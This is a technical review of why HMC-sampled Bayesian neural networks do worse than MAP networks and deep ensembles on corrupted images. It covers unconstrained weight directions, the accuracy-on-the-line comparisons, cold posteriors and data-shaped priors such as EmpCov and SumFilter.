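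Always-black pixels are a special case. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels have equal values in every training image. Their contribution to a neuron is

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2)(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2)(x_1 - x_2)$$

The second term is zero in training, so the data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. MAP training makes the two weights equal. In posterior samples, the difference still follows the prior, so any noise that makes the pixels unequal is multiplied by a random difference in weights.

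The general result covers any linear equation that all the training images satisfy. Let the images have $m$ input values, and suppose there are constants $c_0, \dots, c_m$, with squares that add up to 1, such that every training image obeys

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i x^i = c_0$$

Suppose also that the first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with variance $\alpha^2$. Then for every first-layer neuron $j$, the combination

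$$w^c_j = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i w_{ij} - c_0 b_j$$

keeps its prior distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^2)$ after training, and the MAP solution sets it to zero. If a test image misses the equation by $\delta = \sum_i c_i x^i - c_0$, the input to a sampled neuron gains a random term with variance $\alpha^2 \delta^2$. The MAP network ignores $\delta$.

The proof rotates the coordinates of the input so that the direction $c$ becomes the first axis. The network computes the same function if its first-layer weights rotate in the same way. Rotation does not change an independent Gaussian prior with equal variances, so the rotated weights have the same prior as the original ones. In the new coordinates, the first input is zero for every training image, as in the black-pixel case. A Laplace prior does change under rotation, so this proof covers it only for individual inputs that are always zero.

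Including the bias lets the result apply to preprocessed images. Subtracting the dataset's average brightness changes a black pixel's value from zero to another constant. The training data then constrain the pixel's weight only together with the bias, which leaves a combination of the two free.

Real images rarely satisfy such equations exactly, but directions with very little variation behave almost the same way. Linear regression gives a rough guide. If $S$ is the sum of the squared training values along a direction and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels, the posterior variance of the weight along that direction is

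$$\frac{1}{1/\alpha^2 + S/\sigma^2}$$

In a linear regression with a prior variance of 0.2, a label noise of 1 and 50,000 training images, inputs with a variance of 0.00001 along a direction give $S = 0.5$, and the weight keeps a variance of 0.18, almost all of the prior's. Inputs with a variance of 0.01 give $S = 500$, and the weight's variance falls to 0.002. In a neural network, the balance between the prior and the data also determines how much the weights can vary along each direction, although the model is no longer linear.

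### Filters and patches

Most CIFAR-10 experiments use convolutional networks, in which no weight belongs to a single pixel because the same small filter slides across the whole image. A border that is always black is therefore harmless by itself. The patch of the image that the filter covers at each position matters instead. In the CIFAR-10 network of Izmailov and colleagues, a first-layer filter covers 5 by 5 pixels in three colours, or 75 values.

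A convolutional layer acts as a fully connected layer applied to each patch separately. If every patch from every training image satisfies the same linear equation, the rotation argument applies to the filter, and one combination of its weights has the same posterior as prior distribution. The MAP solution again sets that combination to zero.

In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so patterns that alternate sharply from one pixel to the next contribute little to the patches. The training data therefore probably leave the combinations of filter weights that respond to these patterns nearly free.

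### Tests on weights and on directed noise

Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training data vary along them. They projected the first-layer weights of networks trained on MNIST onto the components of whole images for the fully connected network and of 5 by 5 patches for the convolutional network.

Along directions in which the training data vary little, the weights in the HMC samples had almost exactly the spread of the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. This held for both kinds of network and for several prior variances.

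In a second test, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the MNIST test images along only the 50 directions with the highest variance, or only the 50 with the lowest. Noise along the high-variance directions affected the Bayesian average and the MAP network about equally. Noise along the low-variance directions, where the training data leave the weights free, barely affected the MAP network but sharply reduced the accuracy of the average. This is the most direct evidence that the free weights make the average less accurate.

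The explanation also predicts that averaging will hurt accuracy on clean images when there are very few training images. Fifty MNIST images span at most 50 of the 784 input dimensions, so they leave the weights free along more than 700 directions, and ordinary test images will have components along those directions. Trained on 50 images, the fully connected HMC network reached 53.4% accuracy on clean test digits, against 66.4% for MAP. With 100 images the scores were 65.4% and 74.3%. With 1,000 images they were nearly equal, at 90.3% for HMC and 90.2% for MAP.

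Izmailov and colleagues also tested single networks, with no averaging. They trained ordinary fully connected networks on MNIST without weight decay, starting the weights at random values between $-b$ and $b$. The weight of an always-black pixel gets no gradient, and with no weight decay either, it keeps its starting value. At $b = 1$ these leftover weights have a variance of 1/3, larger than that of the ResNet's prior. Networks that started from smaller weights were more robust to most corruptions. Large starting values also affect the rest of training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the leftover weights, but it suggests that random leftover weights can harm a single network as well as an average.

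Networks trained without weight decay did about as well on corrupted digits as regularised ones, possibly because common software sets small initial weights by default.

All these tests used MNIST, where the data do not vary at all in many directions. They show that the mechanism exists and can be strong, but they do not measure how much of HMC's loss on CIFAR-10-C comes from it.

### Which corruptions reach the free directions

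If free weights cause the harm, the most harmful corruptions should be those that change images in directions where the training data hardly vary. Adding independent noise to every pixel does this. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the variance in every direction. This increases the variance by about 6% in a direction where the training images have a variance of 4, but makes it about 250 times as large where they have a variance of 0.001.

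Affine corruptions, such as shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing, move or reshape the digit without adding noise. Izmailov and colleagues projected corrupted MNIST images and their patches onto the principal components of the clean data. Gaussian noise raised the variance by a similar amount along every component. Shifting the digit did not change the distribution of the 5 by 5 patches, because the same strokes appear in a different place. This is consistent with the convolutional HMC network doing better on affine corruptions than on noise.

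The protection is specific to filters. In a fully connected network, each first-layer unit takes the whole image as input, and shifting a digit can brighten pixels that were black in every training image.

Brightness and fog, where the convolutional HMC network also did very badly on MNIST, seem to work differently. Both move the average pixel value, by 1.44 and 0.89 standard deviations respectively. If a corruption adds a constant $c$ to every pixel, the output of a filter $w$ becomes

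$$\text{conv}(w, x + c) = \text{conv}(w, x) + c \sum_{a,b} w_{a,b}$$

apart from effects at the border. The shift is the same at every position and is proportional to the sum of the filter's weights. If it is large and negative, ReLU returns zero everywhere and the network loses the feature that the filter detects.

The overall brightness of a patch varies a good deal in the training images, so the sum of a filter's weights is not free in the sense of the theorem. Consistent with this, a prior that Izmailov and colleagues designed to suppress the free directions helped with noise but did little for brightness and fog. If the sum did vary as much as it does under the prior, then for 25 weights, each with a prior variance of 1/100, it would have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the brightness corruption would shift the filter's output by about 0.72 in a typical sample.

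### Why ensembles, SWAG and dropout largely escape

Most of the methods that did better than HMC on corrupted images start from ordinary training, which sets free combinations of weights at or near zero. Each member of a deep ensemble, for example, is an approximate MAP solution. Members can differ widely in the weights that matter for the training data, but their free combinations are all near zero, so averaging the members' predictions adds no disturbance from them.

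In a direction that the training data leave free, the likelihood gradient is zero for every batch, so batch noise doesn't move the weights, and weight decay shrinks them throughout training. The weights that SWAG records therefore hardly vary in that direction, and the Gaussian fitted to them is centred near zero with almost no width. With Monte Carlo dropout, if a broken dependence among the inputs doesn't affect the trained network, it should have little effect on random parts of that network.

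Variational inference avoids only part of this harm, and for a different reason. A Gaussian approximation with a full covariance matrix would match the prior along every free direction, so its predictions would be harmed as much as those of the exact posterior. The mean-field approximation cannot match the prior along all of these directions because it ignores correlations between weights.

In the example with two equal pixels, the data determine the sum $w_1 + w_2$ precisely but leave the difference free. Mean-field inference treats the weights as independent, so the sum and the difference have the same variance, which is the variance of $w_1$ plus that of $w_2$. To keep the sum precise, it has to make both weights' variances small, which makes the variance of the difference small too. Mean-field inference is more robust because it can't represent the posterior's uncertainty about the difference.

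An always-black pixel is an exception, because the training data leave its weight free regardless of the other weights. Mean-field inference can match the prior for that weight and should lose accuracy when noise brightens the pixel. This fits the MNIST result for Gaussian noise, where variational inference scored between HMC and MAP, but it does not explain why variational inference beat MAP on brightness.

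Stochastic-gradient samplers are the awkward case. In a poster on the work, Izmailov and colleagues list them among the methods that the problem can affect. Yet SGLD had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10-C in the ResNet experiment. One possible reason is that its chains had not run for long enough to fill the free directions. Along such a direction, only the prior and the injected noise act on the weight. If it starts at zero, its variance after $k$ steps of size $\eta$ is approximately

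$$\alpha^2\left(1 - e^{-2\eta k/\alpha^2}\right)$$

With a prior variance of 0.2, the weight's variance reaches 90% of the prior's when $\eta k$ is about 0.23. A chain with much smaller or far fewer steps leaves these weights near zero and so behaves more like MAP. Measuring the spread of SGLD's first-layer weights along the low-variance directions would test this.

### Deeper layers

The theorems concern the first layer, whose inputs are the images themselves. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues extend the argument to dead neurons, which output zero for every training image. Given the earlier weights, the weights leading out of a dead neuron keep their prior distribution, just as the weights on an always-black pixel do. If a corrupted image activates the neuron, these random weights affect the prediction. How often this happens in HMC samples of a ResNet is an open question.

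*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) makes free directions in deeper layers more plausible. The researchers studied networks with more neurons than they need and approximated the posterior by a Gaussian around a well-fitting solution. Under this approximation, the posterior variance equals the prior variance along any direction, in any layer, where small changes to the weights leave the network's outputs on the training data unchanged.

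Their sampling experiments are consistent with this. On one dataset, they drew 10 million posterior samples from 10,000 chains for a network with four hidden layers. Weights in the middle layers had distributions close to the prior, while those in the first and last layers often did not. The datasets were small and tabular, and the study did not test corrupted images.

Some free directions are harmless, however. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU neuron by 2 and the weight out of it by 1/2 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, corrupted or not. Kobialka and colleagues give the example of a linear network with one input, one output and $M$ hidden units that together represent a slope $\beta$. As $M$ grows, the variance of each weight approaches the prior's, and the covariance between the two weights of a unit shrinks as $\beta/M$. Each weight on its own looks like a random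 draw, but the network still computes $\beta x$ for all $x$.

A direction in weight space harms averaged predictions if moving along it changes the network's predictions on corrupted images but not on the training images. Showing that a deep layer's weights resemble draws from the prior is therefore not enough to show that the layer contributes to HMC's lower accuracy on corrupted images.

Wang and Aitchison (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*. They reused the ResNet samples from the original HMC run and adjusted the signals inside each sampled network so that their statistics on corrupted images matched those on training images. Adjusting only the input images beat unadjusted HMC at every severity, but worked much worse than adjusting the signals in every layer. The first layer therefore seems to account for some of the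 damage and deeper layers for a good part of the rest. Such adjustments also help ordinary networks, so the result does not show that free weights are the cause in each layer.

### Sharpness, blur and contrast

Another possible cause is that many posterior samples sit in sharper parts of the loss surface, where a small change to the weights or the data raises the loss quickly. A MAP solution found by SGD tends to lie in a flatter region. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues plotted the loss of a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with increasing Gaussian noise, and found that noise changed the loss less at the SGD solution than at randomly chosen points in the same region. They argue that lower-density posterior samples, which enter the average but not the MAP solution, are more vulnerable for this reason. The random points were not HMC samples, so the evidence is indirect. This explanation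 would fit the MNIST finding that a single HMC sample does much worse than a single SGD network under noise.

HMC did poorly on blurred images, but free first-layer weights do not easily explain why. Wang and Aitchison describe Gaussian blur as multiplying each spatial frequency in the image by a fixed factor. Blur reduces the sharp pixel-to-pixel variation that rarely occurs in training, so a blurred photograph should activate the free filter combinations less than a clean one does. Frosted-glass blur may be different because it shuffles nearby pixels.

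The results on contrast are also hard to explain by this mechanism. The contrast corruption shrinks each pixel's difference from the average colour, which reduces the response of any filter whose weights add up to zero in each colour. Yet the Bayesian average still did worse than MAP on the contrast images, even with the prior that suppresses free first-layer directions. Pixelation, which caused HMC's most striking loss, creates sharp edges between blocks and might excite those directions. Projecting the corrupted CIFAR-10 patches onto the components of the training patches, as Izmailov and colleagues did for MNIST, would show which of these corruptions the mechanism can explain.

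## The case that averaging adds no robustness beyond higher clean accuracy

Deep ensembles avoid most of the harm from weights that the training data don't constrain, and they outperform single networks on corrupted images. But they also do better on clean images, and networks that are more accurate on clean images are usually more accurate on shifted images too. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that ensembles had no advantage on shifted images over a single network with the same clean accuracy, and concluded that a larger single network would do as well.

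### The relation between clean and shifted accuracy

The argument relies on a regularity that Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) documented in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained about 1,900 models on CIFAR-10, from random forests to modern convolutional networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its clean accuracy. They put both axes on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ by $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 97.7% becomes 2. On many shifts the models then fell close to a straight line:

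$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}) + b$$

The table gives the $R^2$ of the fits, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

| Shifted test set | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, new images collected in the same way | 0.995 |
| CINIC-10, the same classes with photographs from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 |
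| CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

For CINIC-10, fog and a second newly collected test set, Miller and colleagues also varied model size, regularisation, training length and the number of training images. These changes moved models along the line but not off it. If averaging is one more way to raise clean accuracy, it should do the same. An ensemble would then have zero effective robustness, which is the distance above or below the curve of ordinary models.

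### Ensembles on the same curve

Abe and colleagues reused 137 CIFAR-10 models from Miller and colleagues, covering 32 architectures, and trained ten further architectures five times each. For each of the ten, they built five ensembles, each leaving out a different one of the five networks. Any two of these ensembles share three of their four members, so they are far from independent. Abe and colleagues also combined different architectures with similar clean accuracy and repeated the study on ImageNet.

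On CINIC-10 and on ImageNetV2, a second ImageNet test set, the ensembles fell on the same line as the single models. So did the mixed ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a method that trains several subnetworks inside one network. Ensembles and single networks with the same clean log-likelihood or Brier score also had similar shifted scores. Expected calibration error was an exception, with no clear relation between clean and shifted values. On CIFAR-10.1, ensembles were somewhat better calibrated than their clean values would suggest.

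The fitted lines support the claim better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet error rates, the lines explain over 99% of the variation, and the published coefficient is 0.105 for single models and 0.101 for ensembles. For CIFAR-10 against CINIC-10, the coefficient is 0.029 for 54 single models, where the line explains 88% of the variation, and 0.039 for 380 ensembles, where it explains 85%. These coefficients are too small to be slopes, because a slope of 0.03 would mean that ten more points of clean error add only 0.3 points of shifted error. They are probably intercepts that differ by one percentage point of error. Without the slopes, they do not show how far apart the two lines are at a given clean accuracy. The published table for CIFAR-10.1 also repeats the CINIC-10 numbers exactly, so at least one of the two is probably a copying error.

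The larger gap for this report is the lack of CIFAR-10-C trends. The main text refers readers to the appendix for them, but the appendix plots trends only for CIFAR-10.1 and for four ImageNet-C corruptions (brightness, contrast, fog and Gaussian noise) at severities 1, 3 and 5. At high severities, some single models deviated from the trend line, and the ensembles still overlapped with the single models. This overlap is a weak test, since almost any model will fall among such widely scattered points.

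### What disagreement among members measures

CIFAR-10-C does appear in the tests of another claim, that ensembles cope with shifted images because their members disagree more there. Abe and colleagues measured a prediction's uncertainty as $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when all the probability is on one class. Write $\bar p$ for the average of the members' predictions $p_m$, and $V$ for the variance of those predictions, summed over classes. Then

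$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m) + V$$

The same $V$ is the amount by which the ensemble improves on its members' mean Brier score, which is the identity behind the case for averaging. (The paper's main text prints this identity with the sign reversed, but the derivation in its appendix is correct.) Suppose two networks give a frog picture probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for "frog", and the rest to "deer". Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.34, while the average prediction, 0.7 for "frog", has an uncertainty of 0.42. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.26, while the average prediction scores 0.18. Averaging therefore raises the uncertainty and lowers the Brier score by the same 0.08, which is the variance $V$.

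The networks' predictions varied more on shifted images, as earlier studies had found, but the individual networks were also less certain on those images. When Abe and colleagues compared clean and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the predictions varied by almost the same amount. The results were less consistent on CIFAR-10-C than on natural shifts. For example, the members of a DenseNet-169 ensemble disagreed considerably more on severity-5 Gaussian noise than their individual uncertainty would suggest.

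An exact Bayesian average should behave differently from a deep ensemble. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, whose posterior can be computed exactly, to 25 points on a line. Its posterior variance was much larger away from the data than near it, even at the same level of observation noise. They concluded that ensemble members should not be treated as true posterior samples. Their findings about deep ensembles therefore do not automatically apply to averages over accurate posterior samples, such as those from HMC.

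### An ensemble against one wider network

Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, which has the same depth but more filters in each layer. The table includes two models they used as controls.

| Model | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10.1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet-18 networks, averaged | 94.26 | 86.10 |
| One WideResNet-18-4 | 94.28 | 86.26 |
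| Four VGG-11 networks, averaged | 93.72 | 84.12 |
| One WideResNet-18 | 92.77 | 84.61 |

The ResNet-18 ensemble and the WideResNet-18-4 have the same Brier scores, 0.084 on clean images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. They also tended to improve on a single ResNet-18 on the same images. Abe and colleagues computed each model's improvement in Brier score for each image, and the two models' improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on clean images and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. These correlations are about as high as those between two equally accurate models of the same kind. The variance among an ensemble's members thus gives much the same information as the improvement from a larger network.

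Some models deviate slightly from the curve, in both directions. The VGG-11 ensemble is almost a point more accurate than the single WideResNet-18 on clean images but half a point less accurate on CIFAR-10.1. An ensemble of GoogLeNet networks scored 69.1% on CINIC-10, compared with 68.8% for one WideResNet-18-4, although the ensemble was 0.6 points less accurate on clean images.

On CIFAR-10-C, by contrast, Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the filters of single networks gave no gain at medium and strong corruption, while ensembling did.

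Both results could be right, because Ovadia and colleagues did not match the wider network and the ensemble on size or clean accuracy. An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as a single network. Doubling the filters only roughly quadruples them, because a convolutional layer has weights for every pair of input and output channels. If the wider network gained little on clean images, the curve predicts that it would also gain little on corrupted ones. The published box plots do not give the exact clean accuracies needed to check this.

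The wider network may instead have gained accuracy on clean images but not on corrupted ones. It would then lie below the curve through the smaller networks, and the ensemble's gain on CIFAR-10-C would exceed what a single network gets from the same clean accuracy. That would be evidence against Abe and colleagues on this benchmark, but it would not contradict their results on CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, which contain ordinary photographs. The relation between clean and shifted accuracy is almost perfect for those two test sets, but it is weak for several of the 16 corruptions that Ovadia and colleagues averaged over.

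### Corruptions that break the curve

Miller and colleagues found clear linear trends for eight CIFAR-10-C corruptions: fog, brightness, snow, frost, defocus blur, elastic distortion, spatter and saturation. Spatter and saturation are validation types, so the list includes only six of the 15 main types. It leaves out all the noise types, pixelation, contrast and JPEG compression. For several corruptions, they found no linear trend. Many corruptions followed a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and Miller and colleagues did not settle why.

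Gaussian noise is among the corruptions for which clean accuracy predicts corrupted accuracy worst. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) report in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that networks with 92% to 95% clean accuracy ranged from 10% to 50% on noisy CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy explained 39% of the variation. A single network with the same clean accuracy as an ensemble could therefore score 20 points higher or lower under noise, so one such comparison is very weak evidence.

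A simple model from Miller and colleagues shows why noise behaves differently. Take two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let the images of each class follow a Gaussian with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top \Sigma\, \theta}}\right)$$

If a shift multiplies the mean by $\alpha$ and the covariance by $\gamma^2$, it multiplies the fraction inside $\Phi$ by $\alpha/\gamma$ for every classifier. On the probit scale, all classifiers then lie on one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. Independent pixel noise with variance $s^2$ instead adds $s^2$ to the variance in every direction, and the accuracy becomes

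$$\Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top \Sigma\, \theta + s^2 \lVert\theta\rVert^2}}\right)$$

The new term depends on the size of the weights, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, which clean accuracy does not determine. Take two classifiers with $\theta^\top\mu = 1.5$ and $\theta^\top\Sigma\theta = 1$, so both have 93.3% clean accuracy. Suppose $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is 1 for the first and 12 for the second, because the second has extra weights in directions where the images hardly vary. With $s^2 = 0.25$, their accuracies under noise are 91.0% and 77.3%. The same kind of weights disturb HMC samples. Miller and colleagues note that penalising large weights makes classifiers more robust in this setting.

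They tested the explanation by adding noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and the $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Kim and colleagues restored the line by adapting each network to the unlabelled corrupted images during testing, which raised the $R^2$ on Gaussian noise to 1.0. After adaptation, the class means and covariances of the features in the last hidden layer pointed in nearly the same directions on clean and noisy images and differed mainly in scale, which is the condition for a straight line. Adaptation uses the corrupted test images, however, so this result does not show that the line holds under the standard CIFAR-10-C protocol.

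Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and nuisance features, which carry no useful signal about the label, can together make clean and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. They prove a lower bound on the shifted error of linear classifiers under these conditions, but they did not study Bayesian averages.

### Where HMC and the other averages lie

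The experiment by Izmailov and colleagues has no fitted curve for ordinary networks, but each method's results still give a break-even slope. This is the slope of the straight line from the single SGD network to that method on the probit scale. A method lies above the ordinary networks' curve if they improve less steeply than this, and below it if they improve more steeply. The gains in the table are in percentage points over the SGD network.

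| Method | Gain on clean images | Gain on corrupted images | Break-even slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 3.0 | 4.4 | 1.03 |
| SGLD | 5.9 | 7.8 | 0.90 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 0.81 |
| SGHMC, cyclical | 6.2 | 5.4 | 0.57 |
| HMC | 6.2 | −0.1 | −0.01 |

HMC is more accurate than both the SGD network and the deep ensemble on clean images but less accurate than both on corrupted ones. It therefore lies below any curve through either model on which corrupted accuracy rises with clean accuracy. The SGD comparison is uncertain because single networks vary a lot under corruption, but the ensemble comparison supports the same conclusion. This contradicts the broad claim that averaging of any kind only moves a model along the curve. The claim can still hold for deep ensembles, whose position relative to the curve depends on its slope.

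HMC did especially badly on noise and pixelation, but neither is on the list of corruptions with clear trends, so its low scores there might fall within the wide range of ordinary networks with similar clean accuracy. Fog and brightness would make a more precise test because the curve fits them well. HMC's collapse on the MNIST versions of both suggests that it can fall far below the curve even where ordinary networks may be predictable.

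### Later tests

Some newer results fit the position of Abe and colleagues. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) extended the linear trend from accuracy to agreement between pairs of networks. When accuracy on shifted images follows accuracy on clean ones, agreement does too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The extra disagreement on shifted images can then be predicted from the disagreement on clean ones. The trend appeared on other CIFAR-10-C corruptions, CINIC-10 and STL-10, but Kim and colleagues found that it also breaks under Gaussian noise.

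*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) tested whether ensembles need members from separate low-loss regions. The members of its distilled ensembles stay in one connected region and are trained to imitate the predictions of other networks. These ensembles were about as robust as ordinary deep ensembles on a subset of the CIFAR-100-C corruptions. Separate regions may therefore matter less for robustness than the quality of the predictions the members learn, although the method still uses information from outside the region.

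The severity-5 experiment of Zamyatin and colleagues (2026) allows the same slope calculation, although it did not match the models' clean accuracy. Their deep ensemble has a break-even slope of about 0.43. If ordinary networks follow a line steeper than that at severity 5, the ensemble gained no more than its clean accuracy predicts. Monte Carlo dropout fits this argument less well. It was less accurate than the single network on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones, which puts it above any rising curve through the single network, though its different training may explain this.

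*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) tested whether clean data can identify networks that keep their accuracy under corruption. For each of 26 sets of trained convolutional networks, the researchers picked the one with the highest clean validation accuracy and scored its drop from training accuracy to shifted accuracy on a scale from 0 (the best in the set) to 1 (the worst). The picks averaged 0.18, compared with 0.39 for random choice, so clean accuracy was informative but left a good deal unexplained. These scores measure the size of the drop, not corrupted accuracy itself.

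### A comparison at matched clean accuracy

A decisive test would plot posterior averages, deep ensembles and many single networks together, separately for each CIFAR-10-C corruption. The single networks would need to cover the same range of clean accuracy as the averages, up to about 90% in the HMC experiment. Wider networks and longer training are the natural ways to reach those accuracies, since Miller and colleagues found that such changes keep models on the line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on fog. Adding augmentation only to the single networks would confuse the comparison, because augmentation can itself improve robustness.

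For fog, brightness and the other well-behaved corruptions, a fitted curve and a few runs of each method should be enough to show whether averaging adds robustness beyond higher clean accuracy. If deep ensembles lie on the curve, a wider network matches their accuracy, and the choice depends on computation and convenience. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model, because training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy. If ensembles lie above the curve, averaging adds robustness that extra capacity does not.

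For noise, the useful comparison is between an average and many single networks with the same clean accuracy, trained from different random starts, with enough runs to measure the spread. A single curve is not enough. Comparing the average with the typical network shows what a user gains by averaging instead of training a single larger network. The best network would be an unfair baseline that understates the value of averaging, because nobody can identify it without labelled corrupted images.

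## Whether a different prior, temperature or likelihood removes the harm

Averaging alone does not explain why HMC does badly on corrupted images. The averaged prediction's Brier score is never worse than the mean score of the individual networks, and in the noisy MNIST test by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, individual HMC samples were far less accurate than a single SGD network.

An accurate sampler draws from the posterior that the prior and likelihood define. If its samples classify corrupted images poorly, Bayesian neural networks may be fragile in general, or researchers may have chosen the wrong prior and likelihood. Since 2021, several groups have tested the second possibility by changing the model and keeping the averaging the same.

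### Cold posteriors

A cold posterior keeps the prior and the likelihood but sharpens the distribution they imply. It raises their product to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature:

$$p_T(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \big(p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

Tempering raises the posterior density to the power $1/T$ and renormalizes it, so $T = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior. At $T = 0.01$ the exponent is 100, so a setting of the weights that had half the density of another now has $1/2^{100}$ of the other's density. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the MAP solution.

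Cooling also narrows the distribution of weights that the training data do not constrain. If such a weight has a Gaussian prior with variance $\alpha^2$, its variance in the cold posterior is $T\alpha^2$, so a temperature of 0.01 makes its standard deviation ten times smaller. In the earlier example of a neuron connected to 100 always-black pixels, the average false signal would fall from 0.89 to 0.09.

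Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had suggested that cold posteriors might be more robust, and Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this at $T = 0.01$. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 4, their small convolutional network became more accurate on the noise corruptions, but its accuracy over all corruption types rose only marginally and its clean accuracy fell considerably. On MNIST, cooling improved accuracy on some kinds of noise, reduced it on brightness and stripes, and made no significant difference on average. The drop on brightness is odd because a cold posterior approaches the MAP solution, which was far more accurate than HMC on that corruption.

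The CIFAR-10 comparison changed both the temperature and the prior variance, which was 1/100 in the ordinary HMC run and 1/3 in the cold run. At $T = 0.01$, the free weights in the cold run therefore had a variance of 1/300, and their spread was only 1.7 times smaller than in the ordinary run. This may have hidden part of the benefit of lowering the temperature. But on MNIST, where both runs used a prior variance of 1/100 and the spread fell tenfold, the average gain was still small. Free weights seem to explain the losses on noise better than the losses on other corruptions.

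Gains from cold posteriors give little support to the case for accurate averaging, because cooling makes the average cover fewer distinct networks and behave more like a single MAP network.

### A prior shaped by the training images

A more direct fix is a prior that is narrow exactly where the data don't constrain the weights. Changing the general shape of the prior is not enough. On MNIST, Izmailov and colleagues tried Laplace priors, Student-t priors, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a family with adjustable tails. Student-t priors matched or beat MAP on all the affine corruptions, such as shifts and rotations, but every family did badly under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog.

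They then designed a prior for the first layer, EmpCov, from the empirical covariance of the training images. With the inputs $x_i$ centred on zero, it is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top, \qquad p(w^1) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here $w^1$ contains the weights leading into one first-layer neuron, $\alpha$ sets the scale, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that keeps the covariance matrix positive definite. Along a principal component with training variance $\sigma_i^2$, the weights have a prior variance of $\alpha\sigma_i^2 + \epsilon$. In a direction in which the training images do not vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. The training data still do not constrain the weights' component in that direction, so its posterior equals its prior, but the prior now keeps it close to zero.

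With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, values chosen for illustration, a direction with a training variance of 4 gets a prior variance of about 0.2, the same as in the ResNet experiment. A direction with a training variance of 0.001 gets 0.00015. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 along the second direction adds a variance of $0.25 \times 0.00015 \approx 0.00004$ to the neuron's input. Under the ordinary prior it would add 0.05, more than a thousand times as much.

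In a convolutional network, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the patches that a filter covers. The other layers keep an ordinary Gaussian prior. EmpCov uses the training images to set the prior, but not their labels. The likelihood describes the labels given the images, so the labels count as evidence only once.

Izmailov and colleagues changed only the prior, keeping the sampler, network and averaging the same. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 4, their EmpCov prior was more accurate than the ordinary Gaussian prior on almost every corruption, with the largest gains on noise. It was competitive with a deep ensemble of ten networks, especially on the separate STL-10 photographs, and was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched the ensemble on log-likelihood and calibration. EmpCov did not remove all of the harm, since the Bayesian average was still less accurate than a single MAP network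 on the contrast corruption. The paper reports CIFAR-10-C accuracies only in charts, so the exact margins are hard to state.

The EmpCov result is the best evidence that much of the harm came from the prior. However, it comes from one small network with two convolutional layers, where EmpCov was competitive with an ensemble but not clearly better. EmpCov changes the prior only in the first layer, so it cannot help with weight directions in deeper layers that the training data do not constrain.

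Results on MNIST show how specific the repair is. For the convolutional network, EmpCov raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. It did little for brightness and fog, which shift the average pixel value and disturb a filter in proportion to the sum of its weights. Izmailov and colleagues therefore built another prior, SumFilter, which multiplies the usual Gaussian by a Laplace distribution on that sum:

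$$p(w) \propto \mathcal{N}(w \mid 0, \alpha^2 I) \times \text{Laplace}\Big(\sum_{\text{filter}} w \;\Big|\; 0, \gamma^2\Big)$$

With SumFilter, HMC did about as well as MAP or better on every MNIST-C corruption except impulse noise and Canny edges, which replaces the digit with its outlines. SumFilter did not help under Gaussian noise. It was designed in response to the failures on brightness and fog, so its success on those corruptions is weaker evidence than success on new ones would be.

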